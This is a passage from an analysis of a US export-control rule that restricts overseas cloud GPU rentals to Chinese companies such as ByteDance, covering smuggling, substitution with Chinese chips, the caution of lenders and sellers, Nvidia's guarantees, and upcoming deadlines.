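Smuggling is another possibility. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a later Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million. Higher prices give smugglers more reason to take risks, but companies also get fewer chips for their money, so the controls can have some effect even when they don't stop every shipment.

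Chinese chips could replace some of the lost capacity. The House Select Committee on the CCP had described Chinese companies as using domestic chips largely to run finished models, so ByteDance might move that work to Chinese hardware and save its Nvidia chips for training. The switch would take time, and Chinese chipmakers would have to produce enough for ByteDance and other companies in the same position. In the longer run, more orders could help those chipmakers improve, as critics of export controls have warned.

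### The case that the rule will work

The rule makes a plan like ByteDance's very difficult even if some Chinese users evade it. A cluster of 36,000 B200s needs a chip designer, a server maker, a data centre with a large power supply and probably several banks. Any of them can stop the project by refusing to take part, and most would lose more from US penalties than from giving up one Chinese customer. Lenders and sellers began to withdraw before BIS had announced any enforcement action under the rule.

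Nvidia has offered guarantees and promised to rent computing power to help some cloud companies finance their data centres, according to AsiaOne. This support could make banks more willing to lend, but Nvidia may have to pay if one of those companies cannot obtain a licence. Nvidia therefore also has a financial reason to check tenants, one it did not clearly have in March.

The early caution may not last. Sellers and banks know little about how BIS will apply the rule, so it makes sense for them to refuse everyone. Once BIS has granted or denied some licences, sellers and banks may learn which Chinese customers are safe and start serving them again. BIS could prevent this by denying licences for nearly all large rentals, but case-by-case review does not require it to.

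Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, and the 90-day period for existing providers ends around 17 February. Aolani planned to install its next GPUs around then, so it may have to arrange financing for them before it knows whether its largest known customer can stay.
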